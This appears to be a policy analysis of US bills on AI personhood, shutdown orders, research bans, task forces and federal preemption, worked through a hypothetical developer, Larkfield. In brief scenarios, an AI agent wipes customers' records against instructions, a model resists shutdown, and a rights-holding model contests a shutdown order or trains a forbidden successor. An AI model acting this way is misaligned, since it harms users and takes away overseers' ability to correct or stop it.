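The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed available example of a bill to deny AI legal personhood. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. AI systems already lack most of the powers the bill would deny them, so its practical effect would come mainly from its clauses on property and liability.

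| Subject | Position now | What the bill would change |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | No general rule | Ohio law would treat every AI system as nonsentient "for all purposes" |
| Marriage | An AI system can't marry | Very little, unless another state allowed it |
| Company office | An AI system has no legal standing to hold office | Any appointment as officer, director or manager would be void |
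| Property | An AI system can't own anything | Its assets would belong to whoever is responsible for it |
| Liability | Victims can sue people and companies, usually by proving fault | Owners or users would be responsible for any harm the system caused |

The rest of the bill doesn't depend on its declaration of nonsentience. A court could void a chatbot's marriage without knowing whether the chatbot feels anything. The declaration would matter if someone later asked an Ohio judge to protect an AI system from cruelty, because the judge would have to disregard any evidence that it suffered.

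Claggett intends the marriage clause to keep software from gaining the powers of a spouse, who can often make medical or financial decisions for a partner who can't. He told reporters about a woman in Japan who had just "married" her AI boyfriend. Stephen Colbert mocked the clause in a monologue.

The clause on company office would stop a business from naming a chatbot as its chief executive. A human chief executive could still approve whatever the chatbot recommended, which is a more likely way for a company to hand over control.

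The property clause is badly drafted. It covers all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system and attributes them to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those may be three different people. If an architect designs a house using one company's model through another company's app, all three could claim the drawings. Read literally, the clause would also attribute customers' savings to an investment firm that uses AI software to manage them. Courts would probably reject this reading, but Claggett could avoid the problem by limiting the clause to assets that have no other owner.

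The bill makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused the system. If a bakery used an AI system to write its labels and the system left nuts off one, a customer who had an allergic reaction would normally have to show that the bakery had been careless. Under this clause, the bakery might have to pay even if it had checked the labels carefully. But another clause treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would be pointless if owners were liable regardless of fault.

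The bill protects developers from liability for "mere misuse" unless they were negligent or the design was defective. But it defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or has authority over a system, so developers count as owners. Claggett told reporters that he didn't intend to blame companies when people misuse sound software, so he should remove "creates" from the definition.

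The remaining clauses are mostly about safety. Owners and developers would have to prioritize preventing harm and report deaths and serious injuries to "the relevant authorities", but the bill doesn't name the authorities or set a fine. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone. A parent company would be liable for a subsidiary's violations only in certain cases, such as when it had deliberately left the subsidiary too poor to pay damages. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research service, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

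The bill will probably lapse. Legislators have until mid-December to pass it, but in November 2026 Claggett, who chairs the House committee that handles AI, said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The eight include a ban on AI marriage, so his own bill is presumably one of them.

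### If another state allowed what Ohio voids

No state yet lets an AI system marry, own land or run a company in its own name. State laws would most likely conflict over AI-managed companies, which Delaware is reportedly exploring. American courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who its managers are, but Claggett's bill would void an AI manager's appointment in "any" company, which could include a Delaware company that rents a warehouse in Ohio.

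If an Ohio court applied the bill literally, the company could try to escape the lease by arguing that nobody with authority had signed it. A law meant to hold companies responsible would then harm the landlord. A court could still enforce the lease if the company had used the warehouse, but the legislature could avoid the problem by requiring every company that does business in Ohio to name a human who can sign for it.

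States usually recognize a marriage that was valid where the couple married, but they can refuse if it violates their own strong public policy. The federal Respect for Marriage Act of 2022 limits such refusals only for marriages between "2 individuals". A clear statute would therefore help Ohio refuse to recognize an AI marriage from elsewhere, which is the marriage clause's only real use.

Ohio would have much less freedom to reject another state's court judgments. The Constitution requires states to honour each other's judgments, and the Supreme Court said in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that this rule has no general exception for public policy. Suppose another state let people sue AI systems, and a court there ordered one to pay an injured Ohioan. She would want Ohio's help in collecting the money, but Claggett's bill would declare any attempt to hold an AI system liable "void". The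 Constitution would probably override that clause, though she might have to go to court again to establish this.

### Blame, faith and children

Sponsors most often argue that companies shouldn't be able to blame their software. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Maynard feared that a self-driving car's maker would blame the car for a crash, and he thought AI deserved no more rights than a hammer. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* reports. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the Ohio bill for closing this loophole.

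The concern is reasonable, but denying personhood only partly addresses it. In a state with such a law, a carmaker couldn't claim that its car was legally responsible for a crash, but it could still claim that none of its engineers had been careless, and the injured person might get nothing. None of the four laws in force specifies who pays. California dealt with the problem more directly, without mentioning personhood, by forbidding defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously.

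Criminal law presents a similar difficulty. Camuel wants to ensure that people can't avoid responsibility for a crime by using AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). A person who tells an AI agent to empty someone's bank account is already guilty, as he would be if he used any other tool. Guilt is harder to establish when the agent commits the theft unprompted, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the user may not have had one.

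Other reasons are religious. Claggett bases his bill on *imago Dei*, the belief that God made only human beings in his image, and has said that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Nichols, now a state senator, wrote to a law professor that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Such beliefs explain why some sponsors want a permanent rule, since a person who thinks personhood comes from God has no reason to wait for better evidence about machines.

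Sponsors also want to protect children. Maynard cited minors who had harmed or killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives similar reasons for the Tennessee law. At a Missouri hearing, Senator Mike Moon said of an AI companion he had tried, "It never told me that I was wrong." Brittany Pratt, a clinical psychologist who supported his bill, testified that after two days, her eight-year-old daughter trusted a chatbot over people she knew well.

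These accounts are good evidence that chatbots can influence children, but denying chatbots legal personhood doesn't make them less persuasive. Another Ohio bill, HB 524, would address the danger directly by fining developers up to $50,000 per violation if their models generate content that encourages self-harm or violence. That bill is also in Claggett's committee, and he has said developers aren't the problem.

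Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce objected that Moon's bill had unclear definitions, which he expected to cause lawsuits and deter AI companies from investing in the state, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, complained that the definition in Ohio's bill could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software". Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, supported the bill but agreed that its definition covered spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

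A broad definition of AI in the clauses on liability and safety could impose new duties on almost every business with a computer. The business groups are right about those clauses, and a sponsor could satisfy them by using a narrower definition there. A clause on marriage can keep the broad definition, because nobody loses anything if ordinary software can't marry. Scott also wanted an exemption for open-source developers, who may have no income to pay damages with. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

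### Can a legislature declare AI nonsentient?

Critics object that a vote can't settle whether a machine is conscious. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and the article concedes that no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. But the Ohio bill would also cover every future system, and Claggett's claim that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient" goes well beyond the evidence.

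The objection does not apply to the laws that states have passed. Those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee deal with personhood and make no finding about consciousness. The Regulatory Review does not make this distinction when it describes all nine states as legislating on consciousness. Its criticism is fair for the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, which would declare AI systems nonsentient.

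Defenders can also reply that legal status doesn't have to follow consciousness, since corporations are legal persons without being conscious. Dogs feel pain but are not legal persons, and states protect them through cruelty laws instead. Utah representative Norm Thurston made this argument about animals when he supported HB 249. If an AI system turned out to be capable of suffering, Idaho could make it a crime to torture one without changing its personhood law, but Ohio would first have to repeal its declaration that AI is nonsentient.

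Scott suggested that Ohio replace "sentience" with "consciousness", because animals are sentient but don't make rational decisions about important matters. This wouldn't help much, since the bill already denies that AI has consciousness. Claggett could delete both words without changing how any other clause works.

The Regulatory Review also warns that such declarations would discourage research. It compares them to a 1996 law that barred the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control, after which funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is weak because Congress also took away the $2.6 million the agency had been spending on the subject, whereas the state bills don't cut research budgets. A public university might still avoid a question that its legislature had officially answered, but this effect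 would probably be much smaller.

### Repeal, sunsets and reviews

None of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires a review as the science changes. A later legislature can still repeal them, because one legislature generally can't bind the next by an ordinary statute. This is true even in Utah, where the law forbids the legislature itself to grant personhood. The prohibition has more force against courts, agencies and towns, which can't repeal it.

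According to AI Frontiers, the laws are therefore likely to affect mainly judges, who could otherwise develop the common law to recognize an AI system as a person. Judges seem unlikely to do so soon, so the laws have little effect for now. Liebman notes that courts deciding cases about animals have repeatedly left such questions to legislatures. He thinks courts should stop deferring, given how poorly the Idaho and Utah legislatures handled the subject.

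Repealing a ban is politically difficult because legislators would have to defend a vote for "robot rights" at the next election. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years. It also proposes requiring legislators to review the ban if the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, found that knowledge of AI minds had materially changed.

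Supporters of these laws would lose very little from a sunset clause. If a legislature forgot to renew the ban, AI systems would still have no rights until someone granted them. The trigger is less certain to work, because nobody can make the National Academies study the question and people could dispute what counts as a material change. A fixed review every five years would be simpler.

AI Frontiers favors narrower bans, such as bans on AI marriage or voting, that would still let states try a limited legal status for AI agents. It notes that the existing exclusion laws leave open whether software can run a company, so Shawn Bayern's plan for an AI-run company might still work in Idaho or Tennessee. For anyone who fears machine-run businesses, this gap is a bigger concern than the laws' lack of an expiration date.

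### Embryos and corporations

Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but extend some of the protections of personhood to embryos. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo or fetus, and Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development". In *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (*California Law Review*, 2025), Kalantry asks how legislators can justify treating embryos and AI so differently. Some people argue that an embryo should be a person because it has the potential to become one. By the same logic, she writes, AI could qualify if it might one day share human characteristics.

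An embryo that survives grows into a particular human being, but today's chatbot doesn't grow into a conscious machine, because a company would more likely train a new model and retire the old one. Someone could therefore believe that an embryo's potential matters and consistently deny that a chatbot has the same kind of potential.

Kalantry examined the legislative record, contacted sponsors Nichols and Brooks, and concluded that they used genetics, more than potential, as the test for personhood. Brooks told her that AI might eventually show humanlike features but still wouldn't be a person, whereas "pre-birth entities are persons". A genetic test includes embryos and excludes AI, but it can't explain why both states deliberately preserved corporate personhood. In the Idaho Senate, Michelle Stennett called this "not consistent", and Nichols replied only that her bill wouldn't affect corporations.

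Legislators could defend the distinction by admitting that there are two kinds of legal person. Human beings would have rights because they are human, and corporations because their legal status is useful to people. Kalantry prefers the legal scholar Jessica Berg's version of this approach, which weighs an entity's own interests against society's. Applying Berg's test, Kalantry also rejects personhood for today's AI, because it has no morally relevant interests and its developers could use its legal status to avoid paying the people it harms.

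Berg reaches the same conclusion as Idaho and Utah, but her test could favour some form of personhood if an AI system became able to suffer or if its legal status clearly helped accident victims. A genetic test would exclude the system regardless of what anyone discovered about it.

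## The four bills applied to one AI company

The four kinds of law are easier to compare when they apply to the same company. Larkfield, a hypothetical American developer, has three models. Its open model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and anyone can download the weights. Its hosted model took 5 × 10^25 and runs only on Larkfield's servers, where 50 million people use it. A successor that will take 5 × 10^26 is halfway through training.

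Some of the bills also use dollar amounts. If one hosted-model user in 20 pays $20 a month, Larkfield would earn $600 million a year from the model, or about $1.6 million a day. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the computing would cost about $17 million for the open model, $104 million for the hosted model and a little over $1 billion for the finished successor.

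### Under a research ban

If Sanders and Casar's bill became law, Larkfield would have to stop training the successor on the first day, because the run passed the limit of 10^25 operations when it was 2 per cent complete. Larkfield could keep the half-trained weights if the model had none of the banned warning traits, but it couldn't release the model because the department that approves releases wouldn't exist yet.

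The hosted model would keep running unless it had a banned trait, and its users would notice nothing at first. But Larkfield might not be able to improve it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards a model's training total. If the pause used the same rule, any further training of the hosted model would be illegal, even to fix a safety flaw. Larkfield could still train the open model for another 2 × 10^24 operations.

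American rivals would face the same limit, but a company that had released a model as large as the successor a week earlier could keep selling it. The ban would favour whichever company had finished first. Foreign developers could carry on, and after a year a Chinese company might have caught up with the best American models.

By then the new department might still be hiring, and Larkfield's users would have the same hosted model as before. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, Larkfield could legally train a model as capable as the hosted one after about 18 months, and one as capable as the successor after about three and a half years. After five years, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^27 operations do today, nearly five times the successor's total. The ban would probably slow this progress, and the rules on warning traits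 would still apply. If the pause had ended, Larkfield would need a charter and an approved plan for each new system.

The AI systems would gain no rights. The successor would stay in storage, unless the department judged it a superintelligence and supervised its destruction.

### Under a shutdown order

The Kill Switch Act would change little until something went wrong, so this section treats the day of an order as its first day. Suppose the hosted model, working as an agent, wipes customers' records against instructions and causes $100 million in damage. The Act's coverage could depend on the price of renting chips. At $3 an hour, the model's computing cost is just over the Act's $100 million threshold, but at $2.50 an hour it would be $87 million, and the Act wouldn't cover the model.

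If the Act did apply, the Secretary of Homeland Security could cut off all 50 million users. They could move to a rival's service, or to other companies that run Larkfield's open model. Rivals with enough chips could sign them up the same day. The hosted model would stop running, but Larkfield would have to preserve its weights. The company would almost certainly obey, because the maximum fine of $20 million a day is about 12 times what it earns from the model each day.

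Larkfield could probably keep training the successor, since it wouldn't yet be offering that model to anyone. Within a year it could release the successor to the same users, possibly with the same flaw, while the hosted model was still off. The Act might also exempt the successor at first, because its revenue test uses the previous year's figures. After five years the secretary could still lift the order, but few people would want the old model back.

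### Under a task force

An ordinary task force would change nothing on the first day. Larkfield and its rivals could finish their models and decline to answer the task force's questions. The task force might have a draft report after a year, by which time the successor might have 50 million users.

A stronger study bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would start compulsory testing within 90 days and fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. CongressDocket, which summarizes bills, gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, so only the successor would have to be tested. Larkfield couldn't avoid the tests by releasing the successor as open source, because the U.S. Senate text counts that as deployment. A broader package, summarized by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican,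 includes a testing programme of the same name and rules to protect children from chatbots.

Whether legislators acted on the report would determine what Larkfield faced after five years, so the company would be unwise to plan its next model around the report. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces the Obernolte and Trahan draft's provision on CAISI to the House task force's recommendations. But IAPP's *A view from DC* finds that the draft "differs wildly" from the task force's report in many ways.

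### Under a grant of civil rights

If Congress gave registered AI systems the rights in the 1866 Act, and the hosted model registered as one legal person, it could immediately make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would be of little use at first, because Larkfield would still own the weights and the servers. A rival could offer the hosted model a job, but Larkfield could refuse it the computing time to do the work.

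Users' contracts might now be with the model. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Katherine Forrest, the former judge, says that one legal person can own another, and that whether the owner is liable for what the other does depends partly on whether the two kept up the formalities of separate companies. To hold Larkfield liable, a customer harmed by the hosted model might therefore have to show that Larkfield had ignored those formalities. People who had downloaded the open model could also try to register their own copies.

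A hosted model that had negotiated to keep a tenth of its revenue would have $60 million after a year. After five years it would have $300 million, enough at today's prices to pay for the computing for nearly three models of its size. It could hire Larkfield's engineers and compete with the company. If it had no lasting goals of its own, Larkfield could train it to spend the money as the company wished, which would make it in effect a subsidiary.

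### The four laws compared

The table covers the Sanders and Casar bill, the Kill Switch Act, an ordinary advisory task force and the imagined rights law. The last column assumes that the belief behind each law is wrong.

| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Enforcer | What stays lawful for Larkfield | Can Congress undo it? | Cost if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | All developers, including individuals | Training above 10^25 operations, a warning trait, or superintelligence | A new AI department and prosecutors | Running the open and hosted models, if they have no banned trait | Yes, but it can't restore lost years or destroyed models | If people could have controlled advanced AI, they lose years of benefits and perhaps the American lead |
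| Shutdown order | The company that runs a covered system | An incident, such as $100 million in damage | Homeland Security and the courts | Training the successor and publishing the open model | Yes, because the weights survive, though customers may not return | If the hosted model was safe, 50 million people lose it and Larkfield loses $1.6 million a day |
| Task force | Nobody outside it | Passage of the law | Nobody | Everything | Yes, and it usually expires anyway | If there was no time to study, the successor may do harm before the report |
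| Civil rights | Everyone who deals with the system, and the courts | Registration | Courts, when someone sues | Owning and running all three models, subject to the systems' contracts | Only by settling who gets the property and pays the debts | If AI systems don't keep bargains, they hold money that people can't easily take back |

The ban's pause, the shutdown order and Hawley and Blumenthal's tests would not cover the open model, because it is too small for the compute thresholds and Larkfield earns nothing from it. The ban on warning traits could still cover it, but Larkfield couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

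### Combinations and collisions

A research ban and a shutdown law would work well together. The ban would stop the successor but leave the hosted model running. A shutdown order would stop that model, but probably not the successor's training. Larkfield could not avoid either law by moving staff between the two projects. The combination would also make each shutdown harder on users, who would have no newer model to move to and would have relied on the old one for longer.

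Congress could pair a task force with an automatic six-month pause on training above 10^26 operations, triggered if a federal testing body finds that a model resists being shut down. This would halt Larkfield's successor without another vote. Congress can make a rule depend on a later finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president suspend duty-free imports once he found that another country was treating American goods unfairly. But the finding should come from an executive official, because the Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that commissioners appointed by congressional leaders couldn't enforce the law. A task force of legislators could advise the official but couldn't stop the training run.

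Civil rights for AI would conflict with shutdown orders because the hosted model, as a legal person, would probably have a right to be heard alongside Larkfield. The model might contest an order that Larkfield was willing to obey, and one lawyer couldn't properly represent both. Even if the hearing came after the suspension, the government might have to hear thousands of running copies.

A rights law would also complicate the ban. Sanders and Casar's bill would imprison "persons" who broke the ban and dissolve "entities" that did. If the hosted model used its earnings to train a forbidden successor, a court would have to decide which penalty applied, and it isn't clear that either would work on software. A right to continued existence would also conflict with the supervised destruction of superintelligence, so Congress would have to specify in one of the laws which prevails.

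### Who can pass each law

Congress could pass all four bills. Its power over interstate commerce is broad enough for a research ban or a shutdown law, since Larkfield sells to customers across the country. The constitutional basis for a rights law is less obvious. Congress based the Civil Rights Act of 1866 on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and would hardly support a law for software. But Congress can create federal corporations, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), so it could presumably create a similar status for AI systems.

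The president could set up a task force without Congress but would need a statute to order a general research ban. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because no law allowed it. The Commerce Department relied on existing export law when it acted against Claude Fable 5.

Either chamber of Congress can create a study committee without the other's consent. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, hasn't ruled out a select panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress, as a task force might. One of its leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act.

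States have general power to make laws on safety, property, contracts and companies, so they could also pass some version of all four bills. The main limit is preemption, because a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law. A federal law granting rights to AI systems would override the personhood laws in Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee wherever they conflicted.

### The executive order against state AI laws

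Congress has twice declined to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill. According to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), the moratorium would have blocked state restrictions on AI's design, performance, civil liability and documentation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

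President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force of lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

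Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order can't do this by itself, since it only instructs federal officials. The administration can still pressure states through lawsuits, grants and letters like the one that preceded the defeat of Utah's HB 286. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption statute, so Larkfield had to obey every state AI law that applied to it.

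### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given preemption the statutory basis it lacked. For three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The words "continue in effect" would cover existing laws as well, although Tech Times describes the provision as a bar on new ones. Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as one of the existing laws covered. States would keep their general laws and their power to regulate a model once it was in use.

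The draft's ban on state rules covers "any" model, but its federal safety duties begin above 10^26 operations. States could no longer regulate how Larkfield built any of its three models, and only the successor would come under the new federal rules.

In a letter criticising the draft, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

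In July the sponsors moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with a narrower preemption clause. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed weakening the clause further, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She hasn't released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

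Technology companies want a stronger clause. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued more convincingly at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules could drive smaller services out of some states. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

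### What a state could still enact

No federal preemption statute is in force, so a state could enact any of the four bills today. The June draft would have blocked a state research ban for three years, because such a ban regulates development. The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not block one, since a simple ban isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. A company could still argue that the ban defeats the purpose of the federal law. The greater difficulty is practical, because Larkfield could move the successor's training run to a data centre in the next state with little loss beyond the delay.

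A state shutdown law would survive both texts more easily, because the June draft expressly protects state rules on models in use and the FRONTIER Act spares general laws and rules for businesses that deploy AI. If a tenth of Larkfield's 50 million users lived in the state, an order would cut off those 5 million and leave the rest connected. Larkfield might object that the state was regulating business elsewhere, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

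A state could also grant AI systems rights under its own contract and property law, and neither federal text would clearly prevent it. Those rights might have little effect in other states, and Utah's legislature would first have to amend its own ban. A voluntary task force is the safest from federal override, since it imposes no duties that Congress would want to displace. If the state required Larkfield to undergo audits or report incidents to the task force, the FRONTIER Act as introduced could override those requirements, but under Trahan's November proposal they would survive if they were stricter than the federal ones.
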